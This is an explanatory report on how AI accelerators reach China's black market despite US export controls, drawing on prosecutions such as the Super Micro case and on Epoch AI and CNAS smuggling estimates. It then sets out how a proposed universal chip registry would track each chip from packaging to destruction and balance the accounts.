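# Universal chip registries and unilateral export controls as barriers to black-market AI chips

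## AI chips, export controls and chip registries

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run artificial intelligence models. This work consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once, while a laptop's general-purpose processor does a few. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known accelerators, including the H100 and the newer B200. Google, Amazon and AMD design others, and Huawei produces the Ascend line in China.

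The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of AI chips, so a government that can influence where the chips go has some influence over who builds those systems. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to keep advanced AI chips out of China, but smugglers have still brought some in. Researchers have also proposed a treaty under which states would register every AI chip in the world, from manufacture to destruction.

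### Why AI projects need so many chips

AI chips differ widely in power, so analysts usually add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (a low-precision arithmetic common in AI) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. An H100e total doesn't show how many chips there are, since 10,000 H100e could be 10,000 H100s or about 4,300 TPUv7s. It also measures only peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia made its A800 and H800 for the Chinese market by slowing the link through which chips exchange data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and a slower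 link matters a good deal when thousands of chips work on one model.

Training a model takes a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic, which developers can spread over more chips or more time. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete around 70 runs the size of the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Epoch AI estimates that the site then held about 370,000 H100e, which works out at about 5,300 per run. A hundred H100s would need nearly 14 years to complete one such run, and a single H100 would need nearly 1,400 years.

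GPT-4 is small by present standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using a total of about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. The largest single data center held about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and about 760,000 in late May 2026.

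A covert project would not have to match those figures, and the number of chips it needs is falling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, an analysis from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, that better algorithms keep lowering the computing power that a given dangerous capability requires. Any estimate of how many smuggled chips would matter will therefore go out of date.

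### From die to data center

Nvidia designs its accelerators but has them manufactured by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips. TSMC prints many copies of the circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. It then cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

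A die is of little use for AI without a very fast supply of data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, provides that supply. In advanced packaging, TSMC makes a working accelerator by setting the die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that joins them through dense, short connections. TSMC calls its process CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

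The early stages differ in how much of their output goes to AI. Four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), because phone and personal computer makers also buy them. The four took roughly 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output once capacity had expanded during 2025, and nearly all high-bandwidth memory in the second half of that year. Anyone counting AI chips would therefore have to separate them from many other products at the wafer plant, but from very few at the packaging line. Huawei's Ascend chips are a partial exception, because Huawei has obtained dies from TSMC by ordering through other design firms, and some experts believe that it also uses Chinese plants.

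The number of companies handling an AI chip grows quickly after packaging. An assembler mounts the accelerator on a circuit board, and a server maker installs several boards in one machine, which commonly holds eight accelerators. Nvidia and its competitors often sell to these server makers rather than to the company that will run the chips. The server maker may ship the machine straight to a large buyer, or to a distributor that holds stock for a region and passes it to a reseller, which finds the customer. Weeks or months can then pass before anyone switches the machine on.

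Most of the world's AI computing power belongs to the "hyperscalers", the giant cloud and internet companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, to which some analysts add Oracle. Dozens of smaller firms called "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave and Nebius, own AI chips and rent them out. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of the hardware. Ordinary businesses and national laboratories buy chips as well. The owner of a chip may not be its user. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies.

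One firm packages nearly all of the leading accelerators, but the finished chips are widely dispersed. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million chips worldwide. They also cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about enough to power 100 H100s.

### Unilateral export controls

A unilateral export control is one state's rule that certain goods may not be sold or passed on to certain places or buyers without its licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its control list describes the goods by their technical properties, with advanced accelerators under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a sale of a listed good needs a licence depends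 on the destination and the buyer. BIS sorts destinations into country groups. The most important group here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy.

A licence requirement can be a ban in practice or much milder, depending on whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes denial, presumes approval or reviews applications case by case. The policy for the same product can change within months. BIS began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, in spring 2025, and by August it had approved H20 sales on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some other sales to China and Macau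 from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

American export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. Shipping a controlled chip from one foreign country to another (a re-export) or handing it to a new user in the same foreign country (an in-country transfer) can require an American licence, even if no American takes part. Since November 2023, the need for a licence has also depended on the buyer's nationality. BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, wherever its data center is.

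A typical AI accelerator is made in Taiwan and may never enter the US, so US export controls would achieve little if they covered only American goods. The foreign direct product rule, administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extends them to some chips made abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), a foreign-made chip falls under US jurisdiction if it meets an origin test and a destination test. It meets the origin test if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is such a product. Leading chip plants all depend on American tools and software, so in practice every advanced accelerator meets this test. The destination test in the 2024 text required "knowledge" that the chip was going to one of the listed country groups or to a company headquartered in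 an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS has since made the scope worldwide, and kept it worldwide in a November 2026 rule.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the "knowledge" standard limits firms' liability for the end use of their exports. A seller whom a buyer has deceived about the destination may have broken no rule. The United States has broad legal jurisdiction over a chip in a Malaysian warehouse, but BIS still needs a way to find out that the chip is there.

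BIS first controlled advanced accelerators as a class in October 2022, with limits that covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which fell just below those limits. In October 2023 BIS based the limits on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (performance relative to die area), which covered the new models too. Nvidia then designed the H20. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging equipment. Chinese buyers could still try to obtain chips, or computing time on them, through third countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to stop this with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The rule exempted the United States and 18 partner countries, set a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea, and gave most other countries an allocation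 of computing power and a route for pre-approved data centers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but most of the text stayed on the books until BIS formally removed it in November 2026 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

### Universal chip registries

A universal chip registry is a treaty-based record of who holds each AI accelerator in the world and where it is, updated whenever a chip is sold or moved. States would declare their existing chips when they joined, and the registry would cover each new chip from manufacture to destruction. No such registry exists, though the idea is common in the literature on AI treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of chip locations,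 and the eighth would track chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten's own model follows each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. They judge it technically feasible because so few firms are at the start of the supply chain. They set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are a large part of what a treaty would have to solve.

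### Denial and accounting

Ansari's survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms: outsiders can detect it, sellers can withhold it, and anyone can measure it. Export controls rely mainly on sellers withholding chips from chosen buyers, while registries rely mainly on measurement, because they account for the chips that everyone holds, including buyers to whom no one objects.

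A registry can reveal diversion (the movement of a chip away from its declared or licensed holder, place or use) that an export control would normally miss. Suppose a distributor in a permitted country lawfully buys 1,000 accelerators and passes 200 of them to a smuggler. The original sale is legal under an export control, and normally nobody checks afterward how many chips the distributor still has. Ansari argues more generally that US controls assume an ability to check who uses a chip after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but don't provide a way to do either. Under a registry, all 1,000 chips remain on the distributor's account until he records a transfer, so an inspector who finds 800 knows that 200 are missing, though not where they are.

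A universal registry would also cover chips that export controls do not. An accelerator that an American company buys and keeps in Texas needs no export licence, but it would have to be registered on the same terms as one in Shanghai. This breadth makes a registry politically harder to establish, because it needs the consent of many states, including those whose purchases Washington now tries to block. The United States can impose export controls alone and change them quickly.

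States can use chip registries and export controls together. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe combines tracking new chips with a presumption against transferring any of them outside the agreement.

### Covert programs and the black market

A covert program is an AI project that a state hides because it breaks an agreement. No treaty yet limits AI development, so today's buyers of smuggled chips are evading one country's law and are not covert programs. However, a future covert program could use the same smugglers.

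Such a program would have few other sources of chips. A treaty that limited AI training would put declared chips under some form of monitoring. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, starts at a capacity of 16 H100s. Rented chips would leave traces with the cloud company. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant able to make frontier AI chips is, for now, too large and complex to build in secret. A state could hold back some of the chips it already owned when the treaty began, but any others would have to be made by someone else and diverted by someone in the supply chain.

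Small numbers of chips are hard to find after they have been transferred. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot an unconcealed data center of about 10,000 H100e, because it draws some 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. But a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Enforcement therefore relies heavily on controlling the chips when they change hands.

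Export controls already apply at that point, and chips still get past them. How much would a universal registry kept by states reduce the illicit supply, either alongside the controls or in place of them, and what new leaks would it create?

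## How chips reach the black market under export controls

In the cases that prosecutors and reporters have uncovered, smugglers mostly buy AI chips rather than steal them. A company that looks like an ordinary customer orders the chips in a country where the seller needs no US licence, then sends them on to China. Until it does, the paperwork can look much like that of any other sale.

### From lawful sale to illicit resale

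A Chinese firm that cannot get a licence needs someone else to order the chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, models two kinds of front buyer. Some are shell companies that buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries. Others are real cloud providers that buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers and pass on some of the chips. A cloud provider is the better front, because it has a plausible reason to order thousands of accelerators and can show visitors a working data center.

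The seller's compliance staff then ask who will use the machines and where, so the front company supplies papers naming itself as the end user. Some fronts have been unconvincing. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in a Tampa case allege that Janford Realtor bought chips bound for China although it had never completed a real-estate deal.

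The goods then travel to a transit point, usually in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors in Los Angeles described shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore whose papers appeared valid when the goods left the United States, because exports to those countries did not need licences at the time. Smugglers also disguise the goods along the way. Chinese sellers have told reporters of relabeling shipments as tea or toys, and Houston prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a made-up brand.

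In the last step, the chips are sold openly, and sellers can advertise them because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the United States controls. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers claimed an average stock of about 1,200 chips in listings for whole servers and 400 in listings for separate cards. Together, the listings implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls this figure patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can list chips they don't have.

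### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far involves Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

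Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say most of them reached China, but give a specific amount only for a few weeks in the spring of 2025, when the defendants allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion bought roughly 141,000 H100e, so the spring shipments would come to about 29,000 H100e if the mix of chips was the same throughout. That would be enough for five training runs of GPT-4's size at once, based on the figures given earlier.

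As orders from its customer Company-1 grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had room for everything it was buying. At an audit in August 2025, the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that many of the machines on display were non-working replicas and that the real ones had already gone to China.

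The US Commerce Department sent its own inspectors that December. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker moving serial-number labels onto dummy servers to prepare for the visit, and prosecutors say that Sun then answered questions while posing as a law firm assistant. Counting boxes and labels did not expose the dummy servers, but testing a few would have, because they could not run.

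Sun is the only one of the three men who has pleaded guilty. He entered his plea on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). EconoTimes describes a plea agreement of November 12 that records his guilty pleas on four counts and requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. A court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang has not appeared. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or what Liaw and Chang did.

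### Megaspeed and the Taiwanese indictment

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 could have innocent explanations, such as equipment in storage or in transit. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

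Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reported an allegation that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials searched one of those subsidiaries and found server racks without processors. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections.

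In Taiwan, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung also indicted nine people on August 24, 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, one of its newer accelerators, had entered China. At the usual eight accelerators per server, that is about 590 chips, which would fit in very little space but be worth many millions of dollars.

These cases are not a random sample. Large schemes are easier for investigators to find, and American prosecutors can reach people who live in or travel to the United States more easily than those who stay in China. The evidence also varies in strength. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions, which have so far led to guilty pleas and judgments but also to a ruling that excluded key evidence.

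### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the fullest attempt to estimate the total amount of AI computing power smuggled into China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's total.

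The estimate combines two models of the same flow, one counting chips diverted outside China and the other counting chips sold or delivered inside it. The two counts should roughly agree because every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages.

For the diversion model, Epoch AI compiled allegations from indictments and news reports, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated reports and chips that may not have arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

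Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend most on the assumed detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversions were real, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25 percent, and it gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. No one has measured the rate for AI chips, so Epoch AI drew partly on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that detection should be higher than for drug smuggling, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments. This is reasonable for schemes that left invoices and bank transfers, but less so for one that a state organised in secret.

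For the resale model, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20, because the Financial Times had reported that a single reseller sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Some end users import chips themselves, so Epoch AI scaled up the result, assuming that middlemen handle about 82 percent of the chips. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

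Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. This produces a narrower interval than either model alone, and a higher median than one would expect from 530,000 and 700,000. Some of the added precision therefore comes from the averaging method, so it would be unwise to treat the lower bound of 290,000 as a measurement.

There are two other public estimates. CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates, giving medians with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

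| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 and the total | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, total | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
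| H100e, total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The three estimates differ more in the types of chips than in the number. Epoch AI assumed that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67 percent. Epoch AI also assumed that roughly half of those smuggled in 2025 were the much more powerful B200s and B300s. The broad agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI modeled much of its resale estimate on CNAS's method.

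A much higher figure appeared in December 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about one kilowatt per H100e, the ratio behind Koopmanschap and Barten's satellite estimate, that would be 1.5 million H100e, and more if many of the chips were newer and more efficient. This would match or exceed the top of Epoch AI's range, though it probably includes shipments from 2026. The summary does not explain how SemiAnalysis arrived at the number, so the figure suggests only that the upper half of Epoch AI's range is plausible.

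All of these are estimates of hardware that physically entered China. They leave out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to the Southeast Asian route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Exporters need a licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in all five. Exporters are exempt if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction.

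The rule also covers rented chips. In 2009 BIS advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in another country. BIS now requires a licence for chips when the exporter knows they are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

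"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's peak rate of operations, in trillions per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 rates at about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which would take almost two years to do a training run the size of GPT-4's. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips have arrived, and operators already doing so have until February 17, 2027 to get one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

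The rule closes the simplest version of the smuggling route. A firm like Company-1 could no longer take delivery in Southeast Asia without BIS approval, and BIS would have a chance to ask why a little-known company needed billions of dollars' worth of servers. The rule also makes large-scale chip rental by Chinese companies visible to the US government. Previously, these arrangements were largely private between the data center owner and the customer.

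The rule leaves other routes open. A buyer can lie on a licence application, and BIS would then have to judge the same kind of false lease that allegedly satisfied Super Micro's auditors. The exemption for American companies rests on the assumption that they are less likely to divert chips, but the Houston case concerns goods that allegedly passed through a US warehouse, and sales within the United States need no export licence. Smugglers may also move to unlisted countries. BIS can add countries to the list, but it will usually learn which ones to add only after chips have started to leak through them. The rule also does not recover chips that have already left, such as any missing from Megaspeed's sites, and rental below the threshold remains lawful.

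Closing the rental route could also increase demand on the black market. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move their training to data centers inside China, which would need chips. Epoch AI observed a similar effect in 2025, when the ban on the H20 removed a legal supply of chips and gave buyers a stronger reason to look for an illegal one.

Congress had passed no chip-security law by December 3, 2026, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). Members were considering bills to require location trackers on some chips, give Congress more oversight of exports, and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Supporters hoped to attach some of these bills to the annual defense bill, which the president would find hard to veto.

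### Why the controls leak

A seller's liability depends largely on what the seller knew, so responsibility becomes harder to establish with each resale. Nvidia can sell a chip in good faith to a server maker, which can then sell it in good faith to a distributor. By the time someone sends the chip to China, the companies with the most money and the best records may have broken no law. They also have little commercial reason to question customers closely.

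Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that his company had complied with the controls, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Still, the supply chain is complicated, and a company that sells through several layers of intermediaries may not know where its products end up.

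BIS has no national register of controlled chips abroad. In 2025 CNAS recommended that the agency require a notice for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which would give it something close to one. The reports that exporters must now file to use the exemption for American buyers are a small step in that direction, but they don't record a chip's later owners.

Even when BIS identifies a diversion, it may need another government's help to stop it. Malaysian police have jurisdiction over a warehouse in Malaysia, for example, and Malaysia has no general duty to enforce US trade law. Some governments have acted anyway. Malaysia's trade ministry said on November 13 that it was checking with customs officials whether chips had left the country again, and a Thai minister said that her country did not want to become a hub for shipments to China. Singapore's government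 said that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and in 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million in server transactions. Because deceiving a supplier is a crime under Singapore's own law, the men could be tried there without anyone applying US law.

The American rule puts some pressure on these governments, because BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. This threat could work well on a small trading state that wants data centers, but it has much less force against China, where most of the buyers are. Repeated threats from Washington also give other governments more reason to buy chips from someone else.

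BIS is also small for its responsibilities. Its total budget was $191 million in 2025, and its funding for export enforcement had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the annual enforcement budget was $55 million. The White House requested $313 million for the agency for fiscal year 2026, one-eighth of the value of Company-1's alleged purchases.

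Besides its money problems, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have difficulty administering the November rule because it did not write it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS will have to process licence applications under the rule for five more countries and a worldwide rental market.

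### What the controls still achieve

Defenders of the controls can accept nearly all of this and still argue that leaky controls are much better than none, because smuggled chips cost more. Epoch AI notes that they may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and lists one broker whose roughly 2,000 H100s, worth about $50 million at that price, sold for $103 million. Downing (November 2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million, while Nvidia was also requiring its cloud partners to keep most of their business outside China. Buyers would not pay such prices if they could easily get chips elsewhere.

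Epoch AI's median estimate of the AI computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is less than half of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of that year, and the smuggled chips were spread among many buyers. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have ordered directly from Nvidia and competed with American companies for the same supply, so the amount smuggled is a poor measure of how much the controls kept out.

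The evidence on cost is mixed, though. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. Black-market prices may have been high only at certain times and for the newest models.

The argument also applies better to a commercial laboratory than to a covert program. A company competing with OpenAI needs hundreds of thousands of chips and has to earn back what it spends on them. A state would need only about 5,300 H100s for a training run the size of GPT-4's. They would cost about $130 million at $25,000 each, which is roughly the price in two of the cases that Epoch AI lists. A black-market price twice as high would add another $130 million, and few governments with a serious AI program would abandon the program over that amount. One percent of the chips that Epoch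 AI thinks smugglers have already brought into China would be enough for the training run.

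## How a universal chip registry would work

Company-1 had to account for its servers only when someone came to inspect them, and prosecutors say most had gone to China by then. Under a universal registry, the company would have had to explain what happened to each missing chip.

No one has written complete rules for such a registry, but several proposals together cover most of a chip's life. They mainly track chips rather than data centers, an approach that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defends. Secret data centers may be hard to find, especially as developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites, whereas all advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain.

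### From factory to scrapyard

Tracking would begin at the chip plant. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that an international consortium of governments monitor the plants able to make AI chips, for example by filming key machines continuously. Fewer than two dozen such plants existed in 2023. Inspectors there can count only wafers and dies, so each chip's individual record would start later, when it leaves the packaging line as a working accelerator.

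As part of a plan to let governments halt dangerous training runs worldwide, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chipmakers register each finished chip under a cryptographic identifier, built into the hardware or linked to its firmware. Inspectors would compare the new entries with the plant's output logs. If the logs showed 10,000 good chips and the maker had registered 9,800, the maker would have to account for the other 200.

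A sale moves the chip from one account to another. The seller reports the sale and the buyer must confirm delivery, since otherwise a seller could clear a chip from his account by inventing a buyer. If a chip disappears in transit, Shavit would hold its most recent holder responsible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with stricter rules. States would give a central technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and wait for its approval. Inspectors could watch the chips move, and for transfers across a border, both governments would coordinate the route and receipt with the technical body. An unconfirmed delivery, or a shipment that customs officers could not match to an approved transfer, would be grounds for an inquiry.

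After installing a chip, the owner reports its location. Inspectors can confirm the report by reading the serial number on the chip and again through its software. A machine that cannot run would fail the software check, as the dummy servers at Company-1 would have. Remote location checks, in which a chip answers periodic queries from a server, could supplement these visits. The Chip Security Act, a US bill described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, could make such checks a condition of export. The registry would show where the computing power is but not who is renting it, so Al Ramiah and colleagues would also require large cloud providers to verify their customers' identities and keep records of what those customers use.

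Owners could explain a missing chip by claiming it had failed, so Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. A repair shop would take a faulty chip onto its own account. If the maker sends a replacement, the faulty chip's serial number would be replaced by the new chip's on the customer's account, and the faulty chip would stay on the maker's account until someone repairs or destroys it. Nobody could strip a faulty chip for parts without permission.

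Resale would follow the same rules as the first sale, which would hinder black-market dealers. The dealers whose listings CNAS found online can currently sell to anyone with money. Under a registry, an honest buyer could not register a smuggled chip until the last recorded holder released it, and that holder would then have to explain how the chip reached a dealer.

Owners would also lose chips to fires, floods and thefts. Shavit suggests an investigation in the rare case where one owner loses a large number of chips or reports them destroyed beyond recognition. He doesn't say how many is large, and any fixed threshold would miss steady smaller losses. A company with 50,000 chips could report 1 percent of them lost each year, or 500 chips, without a single large incident. To detect this, inspectors would have to compare its losses with those of similar companies.

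The last entry is a destruction certificate. Under the draft treaty, owners could destroy chips only under supervision and by approved methods.

### Balancing the accounts

The registry allows a simple check, which nuclear inspectors call material accountancy. For any holder or country over any period:

opening stock + production + arrivals − departures − destruction = closing stock

Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 registered chips. During the year it makes none, receives 12,000, sends 3,000 abroad and destroys 1,000, so the registry shows 108,000 at the end of the year. If inspectors count only 106,500, then 1,500 chips are missing.

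That is 1.4 percent of the national stock, but inspectors can do the same calculation for each owner. Suppose that nineteen of the country's twenty chip owners have as many chips as they should, while the twentieth, a cloud company, should have 9,000 and has 7,500, so a sixth of its stock is missing. Inspectors would first look for delays in the paperwork, such as a batch that a repair shop received but never confirmed. They would also compare records across borders, because every departure from one country should appear as an arrival in another. If neither check explains the gap, the cloud company has to explain it.

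This kind of accounting works better for chips than for nuclear material. Some of the uranium in a processing plant stays in pipes, filters and waste, so the measured stock never matches the books exactly, and inspectors must decide how large a discrepancy is suspicious. Chips can be counted individually, so even a gap of three chips has a particular cause that someone can look for.

But the check works only if the reported figures are accurate. If the government of the invented country were itself hiding the chips, it could report 2,500 destroyed instead of 1,000, and the accounts would balance. This is why Scher and colleagues want outsiders to supervise destruction and to be able to observe transfers. Somebody also has to count the closing stock, because if the country copies the expected figure into its return, the accounts will never show a shortfall.

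Inspectors would need a separate balance for each model, since a holder who replaced 1,000 B200s with 1,000 older chips would have the right total but much less computing power. The equation also cannot reveal chips that were never counted, either because a state omitted them from its first declaration or because a plant made them without recording them.

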